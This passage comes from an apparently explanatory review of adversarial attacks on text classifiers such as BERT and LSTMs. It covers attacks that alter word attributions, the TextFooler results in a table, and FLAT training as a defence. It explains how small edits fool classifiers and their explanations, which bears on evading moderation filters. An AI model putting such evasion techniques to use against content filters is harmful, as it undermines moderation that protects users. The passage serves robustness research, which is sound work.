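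*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that quantization didn't substantially change models' confidence, although it did change the number of neurons with a large influence on predictions. This result is about the influence of neurons rather than words, so a moderator can't use it to tell whether a quantized filter still blocks messages for the same reasons.

### Does robust training make explanations more stable?

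An attacker can change a classifier's explanation without changing the predicted label. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack that does this by making small edits that considerably change a text's word attributions. It worked to some extent on every model and explanation method tested. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) defines the robustness of an explanation by how much the attributions change relative to how noticeable the edit is.

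Adversarial training doesn't reliably prevent attributions from changing when a text is attacked, because it usually rewards only the correct label. Chen and Ji compared attributions for original texts and versions altered by TextFooler using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of word pairs that keep the same order of importance minus the share whose order reverses.

| AG News model | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Rank correlation |
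|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 93.6% | 11.8% | 0.39 |
| BERT, adversarial training | 90.3% | 30.7% | 0.25 |
| BERT, FLAT | 94.1% | 32.3% | 0.45 |
| LSTM, ordinary training | 91.1% | 45.0% | 0.76 |
| LSTM, adversarial training | 90.3% | 48.4% | 0.76 |
| LSTM, FLAT | 91.0% | 54.2% | 0.82 |

Adversarial training nearly tripled BERT's accuracy under attack but made its explanations less stable. The rank correlation between its word-importance scores before and after an attack fell from 0.39 to 0.25. If no scores tie, this means the share of word pairs that stayed in the same order dropped from about 70% to 63%. Across four datasets and two attacks, adversarial training lowered BERT's rank correlation in five of eight comparisons and raised it in two. In one film review, the attack changed "treat" to "cure". An adversarially trained LSTM still gave the right label, but its most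 important word changed from "treat" to "is".

FLAT (feature-level adversarial training), Chen and Ji's own method, tries to improve both predictions and explanations. It gives every word in the vocabulary an importance score φ between 0 and 1, which sets how often training keeps the word instead of masking it. Training minimises

prediction loss on original and altered texts + γ · Σ |φ(original word) − φ(replacement)|

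where the sum covers the words that the attack replaced and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A further term encourages the model to concentrate on a few important words. If "fantastic" has a score of 0.9 and "marvelous" 0.2, the penalty for that swap is 0.7γ. The developer attacks the latest version of the model, trains it again, and repeats this three to five times. In use, the model multiplies each word's embedding by its score.

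FLAT raised both after-attack accuracy and rank correlation over ordinary training in all eight BERT comparisons. Part of the gain in stability comes from FLAT's design, because giving synonyms similar scores also makes their attributions more alike. The altered texts also differ between models, which could affect the rank correlations. Stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, since an explanation that always picked the first word would be perfectly stable without showing how the model made its prediction.

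Of these methods, FLAT has the best evidence for improving robustness and the stability of explanations together. That evidence includes results for an LSTM, the type of network that Qiang and colleagues compressed. But Chen and Ji trained their models without a teacher, and their LSTM used 300-dimensional word embeddings instead of 10-dimensional ones. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have tested FLAT on a distilled or quantized classifier.
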